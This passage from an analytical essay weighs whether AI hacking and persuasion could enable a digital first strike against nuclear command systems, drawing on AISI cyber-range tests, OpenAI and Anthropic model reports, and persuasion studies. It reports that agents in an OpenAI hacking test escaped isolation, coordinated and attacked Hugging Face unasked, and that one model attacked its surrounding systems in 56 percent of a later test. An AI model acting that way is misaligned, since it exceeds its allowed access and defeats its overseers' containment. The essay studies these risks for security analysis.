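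AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of Mythos soon finished in 6 of 10 attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* gives an earlier count of 2 of 10 for GPT-5.5. These rates are rough because each is based on only ten attempts.

A second range, "Cooling Tower", simulates an industrial control system, the kind of system that runs physical equipment. Mythos failed at first because it got stuck among the ordinary office computers, so the failure showed little about its skill with industrial equipment. The newer version succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts. Cooling Tower is the only one of the three ranges that covers industrial systems, and three successes by one model are weak evidence of what AI can do against specialised military equipment.

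Both ranges were easy targets in other ways. The model started with access to the network, no one defended the network, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concluded that Mythos could attack small, weakly defended systems, but said it could not be sure whether Mythos could attack well-defended ones.

In December 2026, AISI published results from Zero Energy, a much harder range that imitates the network of a company doing sensitive commercial research. It has stronger security, and its designers did not plant a route for the attacker to find. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that these two OpenAI models solved it in every run they completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. AISI had spent five months building the range and had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's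 GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

| Range | Type of network | Successful attempts | Live defenders | Industrial systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Small, weakly defended company | Mythos 6 of 10; GPT-5.5 3 of 10 | None | No |
| Cooling Tower | Industrial control system | Mythos 3 of 10 | None | Yes |
| Zero Energy | Well-secured research company | GPT-6.2 Astra 12 of 12; GPT-6 Astra 11 of 11 | None | No |

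The Zero Energy counts come from Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. Mathur also reports that an unrelated fault cut short a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra. Twelve successes out of twelve are impressive but still compatible with a true failure rate of up to about one in five.

The models' methods may matter more than their success rate. They formed hypotheses about the network, designed experiments to test them and built their own tools. AISI had not seen this behaviour in its earlier ranges. One argument for needing AGI is that an attacker would have to make sense of an unfamiliar system from little evidence. The Zero Energy results suggest that existing models can do some of this, at least when they can experiment freely.

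### What the December test left out

Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists the test's limits. Zero Energy ran automated protection software, but no person or AI system was watching for intruders or responding to them. One standard protection was off for technical reasons, and the network lacked the latest security updates. A setup error gave the models access to internal systems from the start, though they had no login details. AISI plans to fix this and to test models from outside and inside the network.

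Some of the limits matter less for an attack by a state. AISI switched off the models' safeguards against misuse, but a nuclear-armed state could train a model without any. It could also use an open-weight model, which anyone can download and modify. Among models released in early and mid-2025, AISI found that open-weight models trailed the leading closed ones in hacking by 6 to 10 months, and it finds that the gap is now smaller. Zero Energy uses no cloud services, which is unusual for a company network but probably makes it more like a military one.

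Other limits matter more. Zero Energy has none of the old equipment that makes up much of the American nuclear command system. The models also only had to gain administrative control of one part of the network, whereas a digital first strike would have to stop its target from working and keep it from recovering.

The lack of defenders is probably the most important limit. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) called the result a significant step up. But according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, he also said it doesn't prove that AI can reliably break into any well-secured organisation, or that a model could evade a capable security team. He added that Zero Energy may be more secure than many real company networks. Those networks are a low standard for nuclear command, though.

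### How fast the skill is growing

AISI also gives models a large set of smaller hacking tasks and estimates how long each would take a human expert. It then calculates each model's time horizon, the length of task the model can complete 80 percent of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a time horizon of 16 minutes.

In November 2025, AISI estimated that the time horizon of the best models was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026, it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months, and Mythos and GPT-5.5 then beat both trends. Lyptus Research, a safety research firm that tested ten security professionals for comparison, found a doubling time of 5.7 months since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. Lyptus and AISI used different success thresholds, so the similarity between Lyptus's estimate and AISI's later one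 makes both somewhat more credible.

AISI warns that its curve is not a prediction. The longest task it used was 12 hours, and only six tasks took eight hours or more. If the models' time horizon kept doubling every 4.7 months from two hours, they would reach tasks of 10,000 hours, or about five years of work for one person, in just under five years. Even that would not show that a model could gather the intelligence an attack needs, because AISI's tasks are self-contained.

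### What "Critical" means

In September 2026, OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability. This level belongs to the company's Preparedness Framework, its own system for deciding which safeguards a model needs. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives two conditions, either of which is enough:

- The model can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of all severity levels in many well-secured, real-world critical systems, without human intervention.
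- The model can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-secured targets from beginning to end, given only a general goal.

The second condition sounds quite close to what a digital first strike would need, but the published evidence mostly concerns widely used software. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes tests in which the company's experts supervised Astra but could not give it ideas. Astra took 29 hours to break into a version of a browser that lacked some of the usual protections, and another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release. It also gained full control of a well-secured operating system within 12 hours.

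In these tests, OpenAI gave Astra the target's source code and working copies of the software, so Astra could study the design and proceed by trial and error. An attacker would not normally have the source code of a nuclear command system or a copy to practise on.

A state that stole a working copy of military software might get quite far without the source code. The system card also reports a test on privately developed programs in which Astra had only the finished software. Given four tries at each challenge, Astra solved 99.2 percent, compared with 68.7 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. This weakens the argument that unusual military software would stop a model simply because it is unfamiliar.

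Irregular, a security company that worked with OpenAI, tested Astra on real software and hardware. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 86 of 226 challenges, up from 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The success rate on "Hard" challenges rose from 17 percent for Sol to 39 percent for Astra, but Astra solved none of the seven challenges in the top category, "Elite". Irregular saw no successful attacks on "fully hardened targets".

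That finding is hard to reconcile with a threshold defined by attacks on hardened systems. The two companies may mean different things by "hardened", which can describe a browser with its normal protections or a carefully configured company network. We can't infer from either usage how a nuclear command system would compare. The Critical designation is good evidence that Astra can find serious flaws in software it can examine, but much weaker evidence that it could do so in a secret system it has never seen.

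### Getting in and staying hidden

A state preparing a digital first strike must avoid being noticed before it attacks, whereas most criminals can tolerate being noticed after a theft. The state therefore needs a tool that is good at hiding as well as at breaking in.

AI systems appear to be less capable of avoiding detection. The NCSC said in March 2026 that attacks by current models tend to be noisy and fairly easy to detect, according to *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), a paper on AI export controls. In June, *AgentCyberRange* (2026), a study from the Nuwa Frontier AI Safety Lab, found that models performed very differently from run to run, struggled with long chains of steps and left warning signs when a network had defences.

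Both findings are older than Astra, but Irregular's results suggest that Astra hadn't solved the problem. It succeeded in 52 percent of attempts at evasion, compared with 51 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, even though it was much better at finding flaws in real systems. The suite that tested evasion has only 22 challenges, and most of them may test something else, so the similar scores could be an artifact of the test. Otherwise, evasion, the skill a first strike needs most, may be improving much more slowly than better-publicized skills such as finding flaws.

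### Many agents working together

To delay retaliation, an attacker would have to hit many parts of a command system at once. A recent incident offers some evidence that AI agents can work together on a large scale. In July 2026, agents taking a hacking test at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, a research non-profit, reported in August 2026 that hundreds of agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another exchanged messages and joined the attack.

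This weakens the argument that only human officers could coordinate so many separate hacking efforts. But the agents' task was easier than a first strike, because they could share what they learned as they went and did not have to wait for a signal or succeed at the same moment as a missile launch.

The incident also shows a risk of using such agents, since nobody at OpenAI had asked them to attack Hugging Face. A government preparing a first strike would need its agents to stay hidden, leave everything except their targets alone and act only on command. An agent that acted early or chose its own target could alert the victim.

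OpenAI later built a simulated test of whether models would attack the systems around them when given very hard tasks. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to in 56 percent of tests, while Astra (which was not involved in the July incident) never did. That looks like an improvement in control, though OpenAI cautions in its system card that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability in other settings.

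### What more compute buys

The narrow-tools view assumes that an attacker with enough inference compute could make up for a model's limits. Researchers usually measure this compute in tokens, the pieces of text that a model reads and writes. AISI has published results on how success changes as the number of tokens grows.

AI hacking systems can do more when given more compute. AISI's *More compute, more capability* estimates that raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens per task increases the best models' time horizon from roughly 2 hours to 14. No model could finish The Last Ones with fewer than 30 million tokens. Newer models also gain more from extra compute than older ones, so a test with a low token limit can miss much of what they can do.

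But adding compute brings diminishing returns. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a joint study with Irregular, found that each doubling of tokens adds about the same number of percentage points to a model's success rate. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5 percent of the time with 2 million tokens and 30 percent of the time with 50 million. If that pattern continued, the model would need over 100 billion tokens to succeed 90 percent of the time in a single attempt.

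If an attacker can fail without consequences, repeated shorter attempts can reach 90 percent with far fewer tokens. Seven independent attempts with 50 million tokens each would give the same model a 92 percent chance of succeeding at least once. That takes 350 million tokens in total, about 300 times fewer than the single long attempt. An attacker who gets only one chance has to use more tokens on that attempt to make it reliable, and the success rate may level off before it reaches 90 percent.

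The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* finds that performance levels off at some number of tokens for models from every period it examined, and that inference compute can partly replace training compute. A model trained with a tenth of the compute needs roughly 25 times more inference compute to match the larger one. This substitution is less efficient on long, difficult tasks, the kind a digital first strike would involve. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt at Zero Energy, which is consistent with these findings, although a larger budget might have changed the result.

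Money is unlikely to be the main obstacle for a state. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy used 73.1 million tokens and cost $168, or about $2.30 per million tokens. AISI says an agent can use billions of tokens on work that takes a human a week. At $2.30 per million, one to ten billion tokens would cost $2,300 to $23,000.

If an operation would take 100 human experts five years, or about 25,000 person-weeks, the tokens for AI to do the same work would cost between $60 million and $600 million. This estimate is crude because nobody knows whether such a project divides neatly into week-long tasks, but a major nuclear power could afford it. If compute were the only obstacle, narrow tools would probably suffice.

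### Obstacles that more attempts cannot overcome

AISI finds that extra compute helps most when a model can check its own work, for instance by running a program to see whether an attack succeeds. It helps little when feedback is weak or absent. On a set of health questions, every model stopped improving within its usual budget.

Searching for flaws in software that the attacker can copy is therefore an ideal use of compute. The attacker can run thousands of copies on its own machines, and a failed attempt reveals nothing to the victim. Commercial software that a military uses is exposed in this way, and so is any military software that spies have stolen. That makes the Pentagon's past losses of design information more worrying now than in 2013.

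Without a copy of the system, a model could still reason about how the system probably works, but it couldn't test its guesses. More compute would let it generate more guesses but wouldn't help it choose between them. Some of the missing facts, such as which backup radio a particular crew would use, aren't in the software.

The attacker could learn more by probing the real system, but each probe might alert the defender. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each attempt has a 1 percent chance of succeeding and a 10 percent chance of alerting the defender, who then shuts the attacker out. If neither happens, the attacker can try again. Even with no limit on attempts, its chance of succeeding is only about 9 percent, whereas 300 attempts would give it a 95 percent chance if there were no risk of detection.

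Compute could still help indirectly in this example. If the attacker used it to practise on a copy and raised the chance of success per attempt to 10 percent, the attacker would succeed overall half the time. Halving the risk of detection instead would only raise the overall chance of success from 9 to 17 percent. In either case the attacker would have to improve each attempt, because making more attempts would achieve almost nothing.

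An attacker with more compute still needs to recruit someone to carry an attack across an air gap, though an AI system might help to identify or persuade that person. All these obstacles can weaken over time, for example if an insider supplies a copy of the target system or a military replaces unusual equipment with commercial products. How much compute an attacker has therefore matters less than how much it has already learned about the target. Two states with the same AI system could have very different chances against the same opponent if one had spent ten years spying on that opponent.

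### Stuxnet and the record so far

Stuxnet, which damaged centrifuges at an Iranian enrichment plant, shows how much of a difficult operation can lie outside the programming. The plant's control systems had no internet connection, and the attackers needed detailed knowledge of its equipment. According to press reports, they also built a copy to rehearse on, using centrifuges like Iran's. Today's AI systems benefit greatly from this kind of practice, but setting it up took the attackers a great deal of intelligence work and access to rare machinery.

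Suppose, again with invented numbers, that such an operation took two years of engineering and three years of intelligence gathering and rehearsal. If AI made the engineering ten times faster, the total would fall from five years to a little over three. AI could also speed up the intelligence work, for example by sorting stolen documents, but somebody would still have to steal them.

Stuxnet also had an easier goal than a digital first strike. It could damage a few machines at a time over many months, and the breakdowns could pass for ordinary faults. If it failed one day, it could work the next. Even so, its strategic effect was fairly modest for an operation that two capable states had prepared for years. Iran replaced the damaged centrifuges and continued to enrich uranium.

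Weisiger uses Russia's war against Ukraine as evidence that cyberattacks rarely leave an enemy defenceless. One attack in that war more closely matches the timing of a first strike, when disruption could do most harm. About an hour before the full-scale invasion in February 2022, hackers attacked the American company Viasat's satellite network, which the Ukrainian military used. Western governments blamed Russia. The attack cut off thousands of users in Ukraine and many more elsewhere in Europe, but Ukraine's forces had other ways to communicate and kept fighting.

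How reassuring this record is depends on why the effects were small. If attackers lacked skilled hackers, AI could change the outcome, because it lowers the cost of skilled labour. Better hacking would help the attacker less if the victims coped by repairing the damage or switching to alternatives. The Viasat attack suggests the second explanation, since the hackers did what they set out to do and Ukraine used other links. It also shows that a state can time a disruptive cyberattack to coincide with a military assault, which an attacker aiming for delay would have to do.

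## Whether today's best hacking systems are narrow tools

The strongest hacking systems of 2026 are hard to classify as either narrow tools or AGI, though the narrow-tools view and the AGI view both assume that people can tell the two apart. Mythos and GPT-6 Astra are both general-purpose models. OpenAI describes Astra analysing scientific data, building a website and testing whether it works. The term "AI hacking tool" may describe one use of such a model better than the model itself.

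Neither model is narrow under Mishra and Reiner's strict definition, because both work across many fields. The looser definition classifies a system by what its operators use it for. But under that definition, an AGI that a government used only to search for software flaws would be a narrow tool, which can't be what anyone in this debate means.

### Where Mythos's hacking skill came from

The narrow-tools argument assumes that an AI system could be good at hacking while being poor at most other things. Anthropic's account of Mythos doesn't fit this very well. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that performs strongly in general and is "strikingly capable" at computer security. Anthropic attributes its strength in security directly to its broader ability, because a model that understands complex software well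 enough to modify it can also find the flaws in it. According to the newsletter article *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, Anthropic did not train the model on security tasks, and the skill came from training in coding, reasoning and working autonomously.

This is a company's description of its own training, and outsiders can't check it. Even if the model wasn't trained on security tasks, its training data presumably included a great deal of text about security. Even if hacking skill did come with general ability in this case, someone might be able to produce it another way.

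A model trained only for hacking seems feasible. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), a paper from OpenAI, uses the example of AlphaGo to argue that deep learning can master any challenge where success is measurable, given enough computing power and data. AlphaGo was built only to play the board game Go, and it played at a superhuman level in 2016. It is often easy to measure whether an attack on software has worked, so the same approach could suit hacking. But there doesn't seem to be a public example of a hacking-only model that matches Mythos.

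Anthropic has also tried to separate the skills in the other direction. While training Claude Opus 4.7, which it released shortly after announcing Mythos, it experimented with reducing the model's hacking ability more than its other abilities. Opus 4.7 is weaker than Mythos at hacking, but it is also less capable in general, so the comparison doesn't show whether the experiment worked. Even a clear success wouldn't show that a model can be good at hacking without being general, which is what the narrow-tools view requires.

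Pruet and colleagues report that large improvements in mathematics, coding and writing have tended to arrive together. If that continues, they expect the group that first crosses one important threshold to be the first to cross many. They also discuss "spiky AI", which has extraordinary abilities in a few areas, and give cybersecurity as an example. Both patterns can occur at once, since a model can improve in every area but faster in one.

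The correlation makes it less likely that a state would have a large lead in hacking alone. A state with the best hacking model would probably also have some of the best AI for planning and for analysing intelligence. It might not need those abilities, but it would probably use them.

### Systems built for the purpose

The best public comparison is the AI Cyber Challenge, a two-year competition run by DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency. Entrants built systems to find and repair flaws in open-source software. The rules prohibited human interaction with the systems during the final, according to Trail of Bits (2025), the security company that came second.

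Cybersecurity Dive reports that 42 teams took part in the semi-finals and seven reached the final, where their systems searched 54 million lines of code. DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* gives the combined results:

- The organisers had planted 70 flaws. The finalists found 54 of them and repaired 43.
- They also found 18 real flaws that the organisers had not planted.
- A repair took 45 minutes on average.
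- The teams spent $359,000 on computing, including $82,000 on 1.9 million queries to language models. Each successful task cost about $152.

These purpose-built systems relied heavily on general language models. Theori, which came third, mainly used Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *#DEFCON*, one of the team's leaders said the system would still function without its non-AI part. The other two prizewinners combined language models with older techniques such as fuzzing, which feeds a program many unusual inputs to see whether it breaks. A member of the winning team told Georgia Tech (2025) that they had started the competition as "AI skeptics" and now believed in the potential of language models.

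The competition steered entrants towards language models. *SoK* (2026), an academic review of the competition, says that DARPA's challenge was to build autonomous systems that use them. Axios reports that Google, Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI each gave the participants more than $1 million in model credits. The final therefore shows that general models work well inside a specialised system, but not that such a system needs them. Language models also accounted for less than a quarter of the spending, so older techniques and ordinary computing around the models probably mattered a good deal.

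The 18 real flaws are hard to compare with the thousands that Anthropic says Mythos found, nearly all without human steering, because the finalists had a fixed set of programs, a limited budget and models from about a year earlier. Nobody seems to have given a purpose-built system and a 2026 general model the same task and budget. The best hacking system today is quite possibly a combination of the two, with specialised software directing a general model.

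The software around a model can be narrow even when the model itself is not. Supporters of the narrow-tools view can argue that the AI Cyber Challenge systems did only one job, but critics can respond that the systems relied on a model's general abilities to do it.

### Whether Astra counts as AGI

If the best hacking models aren't narrow, they might still fall well short of AGI. Whether they do depends heavily on the definition.

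*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed published definition. Two of the three people who wrote *Superintelligence Strategy* also worked on it. The paper defines AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. It adapts psychological tests for people to score ten abilities, each worth 10 percent, and an AI system must score 100 percent to count as AGI. GPT-4 scored 27 percent and GPT-5 scored 57 percent. GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics and in reading and writing, 7 out of 10 for reasoning about new problems, and zero for storing long-term memories.

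On this definition, a system that can't form lasting memories can't score above 90 percent, however good it is at everything else. Developers often work around the problem by giving a model a huge amount of text to process at once. Hendrycks and colleagues call this a "capability contortion" and say it fails on tasks that need days or weeks of accumulated context. Preparing a digital first strike would be such a task.

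ARC Prize, a foundation that publishes tests of AI systems, defines AGI as a system that can learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human. The foundation's ARC-AGI-3 test consists of puzzle games without instructions, so players have to discover the rules and the goal by trial and error. ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public, and people can solve all the games.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7 percent with the standard harness, the software that connects a model to the test. This harness lets the model carry forward only the notes it writes. Astra scored 99.9 percent with a harness that uses OpenAI's own features for preserving the model's hidden reasoning and condensing long conversations.

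OpenAI had already complained that the standard harness understated what its models could do. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had passed the first level. GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels with OpenAI's harness. ARC Prize now publishes both kinds of score, but it believes a future AGI should be able to succeed with the standard harness.

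ARC Prize also said it was not claiming Astra is AGI. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, co-founder Mike Knoop wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet". High scores are no longer unusual. By late November 2026, ARC Prize's *Results* listed six models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic scoring above 96 percent, but did not show which harness produced each score.

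Astra passes if ARC-AGI-3 is taken as the whole test of human-like learning, because with OpenAI's harness it used fewer actions than the median successful human on 96 percent of the levels. It would not meet the definition from Hendrycks and colleagues if it still can't store long-term memories. Nobody seems to have published a score for Astra on that definition, but a model that depends on outside software to manage its memory seems unlikely to get full marks.

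Both disputes are partly about whether help with memory counts as part of the system. That may be a good question for a theory of intelligence, but an attacker would use whichever harness worked better, regardless of the answer.

Hendrycks and colleagues seem to recognise that a dangerous system need not be an AGI. They define "Cyberwarfare AI" separately, as an AI that can design and carry out sophisticated cyber campaigns against critical infrastructure, including defence networks. They list it among strategically relevant kinds of AI, some of which they say could arrive before or after AGI. This gives the narrow-tools view limited support, because a system could meet the definition by successfully attacking a defence network without coming close to preventing a nuclear power from retaliating.

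### The disagreement without the labels

It may be more useful to drop the labels and ask which abilities a digital first strike would need. At least five are in dispute:

| Ability | What current AI systems have shown | What human staff could add |
|---|---|---|
| Finding flaws | Strong results on software they can examine, often without help | Expertise, but far more slowly |
| Learning an unfamiliar system | Strong results in games and test networks they can explore freely | Engineers and knowledge from spying |
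| Long planning | Long chains of work on self-contained tasks, with doubts about lasting memory | Military planners |
| Reading people | Little evidence about trained officers or national leaders | Intelligence analysts, linguists and psychologists |
| Judging success | Good where a program can check the result, poor where feedback is missing | Experience, but often not the missing facts |

A model doesn't always have all of these abilities. In ARC Prize's table, Inkling 2 Small scores 96.5 percent on the foundation's first set of puzzles, which are static, but under 3 percent on the interactive games. GPT-5.6 Sol scores 97.5 percent on the static puzzles and just under 8 percent on the games, though its score on the games would be higher with OpenAI's harness. GPT-5.6 Sol was also a capable hacking model, but it never solved AISI's hardest network. Astra, which is much better at the games,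 solved that network every time. Two models are too few to prove anything, but this is what one would expect if finding flaws and learning an unfamiliar system were separate abilities and a difficult network required both.

ARC Prize also counts the actions a player takes in the games. This matters for hacking because an intruder that learns from fewer actions has fewer chances to set off an alarm. But the games follow fixed rules, and nobody in them tries to mislead the player. ARC Prize says they don't represent the complexity of the real world.

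### What has to be in one system

Two abilities need to be in the same AI system when work has to pass between them faster than people can transfer it. This is probably true of finding flaws in a target and learning how the target works. Each discovery about the target suggests new places to look for flaws, and a model may switch between the two tasks thousands of times. Having an analyst approve every step would waste most of the model's speed. This is a good argument against the strictest kind of narrow tool, which can't learn about a new kind of target at all.

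The argument is much weaker for long-term planning and reading people. A state would have months or years to prepare, and its planners and analysts could work alongside the AI throughout. They already do this in ordinary operations. When AISI tested Mythos, its staff explicitly directed the model to attack and gave it network access. The AI Cyber Challenge banned human help during the final, but the teams had spent two years deciding how their systems should work, and DARPA had chosen the targets.

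A state might also combine several specialised AI systems. Mishra and Reiner describe multi-agent systems, in which AI agents with different specialities divide up a problem and together do things that none could do alone. One of their examples is Ukraine's Delta platform, which combines drone footage, electronic signals and battlefield maps into a picture for commanders. The commanders act on that picture, so people still supply much of the judgement.

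*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which compares definitions of AGI, points out that the one from Hendrycks and colleagues doesn't specify whether performing well when prompted is enough. If it is, a system could count as AGI and still need staff to tell it what to do next.

Staff are a worse substitute once an attack begins. If the attacker has half an hour to delay its victim's decision, people won't have time to study a surprising response and tell the AI what it means. The AI will have to interpret the response itself, unless the planners foresaw it. A system with all five abilities would have an advantage because it could revise its own plan in time, but the attacker would have to trust it to do that without supervision.

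Staff also limit how much an attacker gains from faster AI. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people do a fifth of the work of preparing an operation, and AI makes the other four-fifths a hundred times faster. The whole job gets only about five times faster, because the human work still takes as long as before. If more general AI cut the human share to one-fiftieth, the job would get about 34 times faster. In this example, generality would save a lot of time but wouldn't make anything newly possible.

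That time could still determine whether a rival repairs its command system before the attacker is ready. A large staff also makes the plan harder to keep secret, since any of hundreds of people could reveal it.

But neither more staff nor a more general AI would necessarily help judge success. Whether a submarine crew would still fire after losing contact may depend on a sealed letter that no outsider has read. An AGI could guess the letter's contents better than a hacking tool could, and perhaps so could an experienced analyst, but neither would know what it says.

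## Whether influence campaigns could stop or distort a nuclear decision

Plenty of evidence shows that AI systems can persuade people, but almost none of it concerns military officers or national leaders. Influence can also take several forms, which would affect a nuclear decision in very different ways. A state can run a mass campaign to change a whole population's opinions. It can try to persuade a few officials, perhaps over months. It can also feed false information to leaders and officers in a crisis, when they would have to believe it for only a few minutes. To help a digital first strike, any of these would have to keep the victim from launching, and frightening the victim into launching would be worse for the attacker than doing nothing.

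### Mass campaigns

The Cipher Brief's *The Last Undefended Perimeter* reports that researchers at Sensity AI, a company that detects synthetic media, documented more than a thousand AI-generated videos in a Russian campaign. Some targeted Ukrainian soldiers with messages about failed leadership and the futility of fighting on. Others aimed to exhaust civilians or to make Western audiences doubt the value of supporting Ukraine. According to the article, Russia mainly wants to leave people unsure what to believe, and is largely succeeding. But the number of videos doesn't show whether any soldier disobeyed an order.

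A mass campaign couldn't do much in the minutes after a warning, because the public has no part in the decision. Over years it might do more, for instance by turning voters against paying for spare command aircraft, but an attacker could hardly rely on that result when planning a strike.

During a crisis, a mass influence campaign seems more likely to provoke retaliation than to prevent it. When India and Pakistan fought in May 2025, false claims spread that cities and military equipment had been destroyed and soldiers captured. According to the Lowy Institute, AI-generated half-truths obscured each country's view of the other, but observers quickly exposed the claims as disinformation. If people had kept believing that the enemy had destroyed one of their cities, their government would have faced pressure to retaliate.

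### What the persuasion experiments measured

There is much better evidence for persuasion aimed at individuals, though it comes from members of the public. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, ran three experiments with 76,977 adults in the UK. Participants rated their agreement with political statements, chatted by text with one of 19 language models that tried to change their minds, and then rated their agreement again. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. The researchers compared participants' final opinions, on a 100-point scale, with those of people who had no persuasive conversation.

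Larger models were slightly more persuasive, gaining about 1.6 points for each tenfold increase in the computing power used for training. Training methods made a bigger difference. Two versions of GPT-4o that the researchers assumed were the same size differed by 3.5 points, slightly more than the gain they expected from a hundredfold increase in computing power. The researchers also trained a second model to predict which of at least 12 draft replies would persuade a listener most, and used it to choose the replies of a small, freely available model. This raised the small model's effect from about 6 points to 9, matching the older version of GPT-4o.

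This supports Kokotajlo's view that an AI system could become persuasive without being able to do everything else a person can. An attacker who wants a persuasive model seems to need the right training more than a bigger model. But the researchers estimate that even the best combination of settings would have moved opinions by only about 16 points, or 26.5 points among people who disagreed at first.

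Tailoring the argument to each participant, using their own explanation of their views or details such as age and party, added only 0.43 points on average and never more than 1. Telling the model to focus on facts and evidence worked better, making it 27 percent more persuasive than simply telling it to be persuasive. But only 62 percent of the newer GPT-4o's claims were accurate when it was told to focus on facts, compared with 78 percent under other instructions. False claims didn't seem to help by themselves, because a model told to make up its facts became no more persuasive.

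Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, went on to compare AI with skilled people. They ran four experiments, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 participants, and offered the best human persuaders prizes of up to £1,000. AI moved opinions on UK policy further than every group of people it faced:

- 8.2 points further than ordinary members of the public;
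- 5.6 points further than the top performers in an online persuasion tournament;
- 4.6 points further than elite debaters, including four world champions;
- 5.9 points further than professional canvassers.

After about eight hours of coaching with the AI that had beaten them, 43 of the debaters faced it again and still lost by 4.1 points.

The last experiment measured behaviour. Participants talked to an AI or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for Save the Children for years, and could then give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with a neutral conversation, the AI increased donations by an average of 21 pence and the canvassers by about 7 pence.

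AI's advantage seems to come from producing more text in less time. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the coached debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers held AI to human length and speed, it did no better than the debaters. Its effect on opinions also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, the researchers could no longer detect any effect on giving.

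### From survey volunteers to launch officers

The people in these experiments were in a very different position from anyone making or carrying out a nuclear decision:

| | Persuasion experiments | Nuclear decision |
|---|---|---|
| **People** | Volunteers from an online survey site | A national leader and trained, vetted officers |
| **Request** | Change an opinion, or give away part of £1 | Disbelieve a warning, or refuse a valid order |
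| **Contact** | Private text chat with a stranger | Mostly protected channels, with checks on identity |
| **Others present** | None | Advisers or fellow crew members |
| **Rules** | None about what to conclude | Rehearsed procedures |

A shift of 16 points on an opinion scale therefore doesn't mean that 16 percent of officers would refuse an order. Nobody seems to have published an experiment on such refusals, and a realistic one would be hard to design.

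Even an extraordinarily persuasive attacker would struggle to stop every crew from firing. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the attacker had a 90 percent chance of dissuading any one crew, and that ten crews decided independently. The chance that all ten would hold their fire is only about 35 percent.

In the United States, the President is a more tempting target because he alone has the authority to order retaliation. The attacker might even have a good argument against retaliating: if its missiles had destroyed the silos but spared the cities, retaliation would invite an attack on the cities. A President might hold back for that reason even if no AI tried to persuade him. But his advisers would already know the argument, and the attacker would risk losing its own cities if he retaliated anyway.

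In the emergency conference after a warning, an AI would also lose its main advantage, because the conference is a conversation and an AI impersonating an adviser could speak no faster than a person. If AI persuades people by writing so much, it might do no better there than a very good human debater. Hackenburg and colleagues tested only text, though, so speech could turn out differently. Their typical conversation on UK policy also took 14 minutes, about as long as the shortest warning of an attack from another continent.

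Attackers might get further by targeting nuclear personnel before a decision arises. Shaw, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Nuclear Security Implications of AI and Emerging Technologies*, report what 32 experts, who did not all agree, told the Nuclear Threat Initiative. One concern was that data from phones and social media could help an adversary identify many of the people who run a nuclear force. The adversary could then harass, blackmail or distract them, or nudge their behaviour with private messages. Militaries screen these people for poor judgement and doubtful loyalty, but Shaw and colleagues point out that the screening assumes nobody is trying to make them vulnerable.

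The report cites a study in which a computer model that had seen 500 of someone's social media actions could judge their personality better than their spouse could. Judging someone's personality doesn't show that a model could change what they do under orders. The small benefit of personalisation in the 2025 experiments is another reason for caution, although those models had only a few facts about each person, not years of surveillance data.

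The experiments mostly concerned opinions on policy, so they are perhaps most relevant to persuasion in peacetime. An official who half agrees that a backup command post costs too much should be easier to persuade than an officer holding a valid launch order. Closing such a post could make a later attack easier, but the targeted country would have years to reverse the decision.

### False information in a crisis

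The experts whom Shaw and colleagues interviewed also worried that false information could reach a President during a crisis. It could make the President retaliate for an attack that never happened. It could also cast doubt on reports of a real attack, or on whether the country's own forces were ready and loyal, and only those doubts would help a digital first strike.

Much of the public concern is about false warnings of attack. In the Foreign Affairs article *How Deepfakes Could Lead to Doomsday*, Dumbacher (2025) warns that a deepfake (a convincingly altered video, image or recording) could persuade a leader that a first strike was under way. Officials checking a warning may look at social media and foreign news as well as satellite data, and could come across a fake in the process.

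AI that interprets warning data could also report an attack that isn't there. There have been no nuclear attacks since 1945, so developers would have to train it on missile tests and synthetic data. Dumbacher wants to keep AI out of early warning for this reason. It may be too late for that, because participants in a workshop described by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS, 2025) broadly agreed that some warning and signal-processing systems already use AI. But some of the experts Shaw and colleagues interviewed thought new technology could make warnings more reliable.

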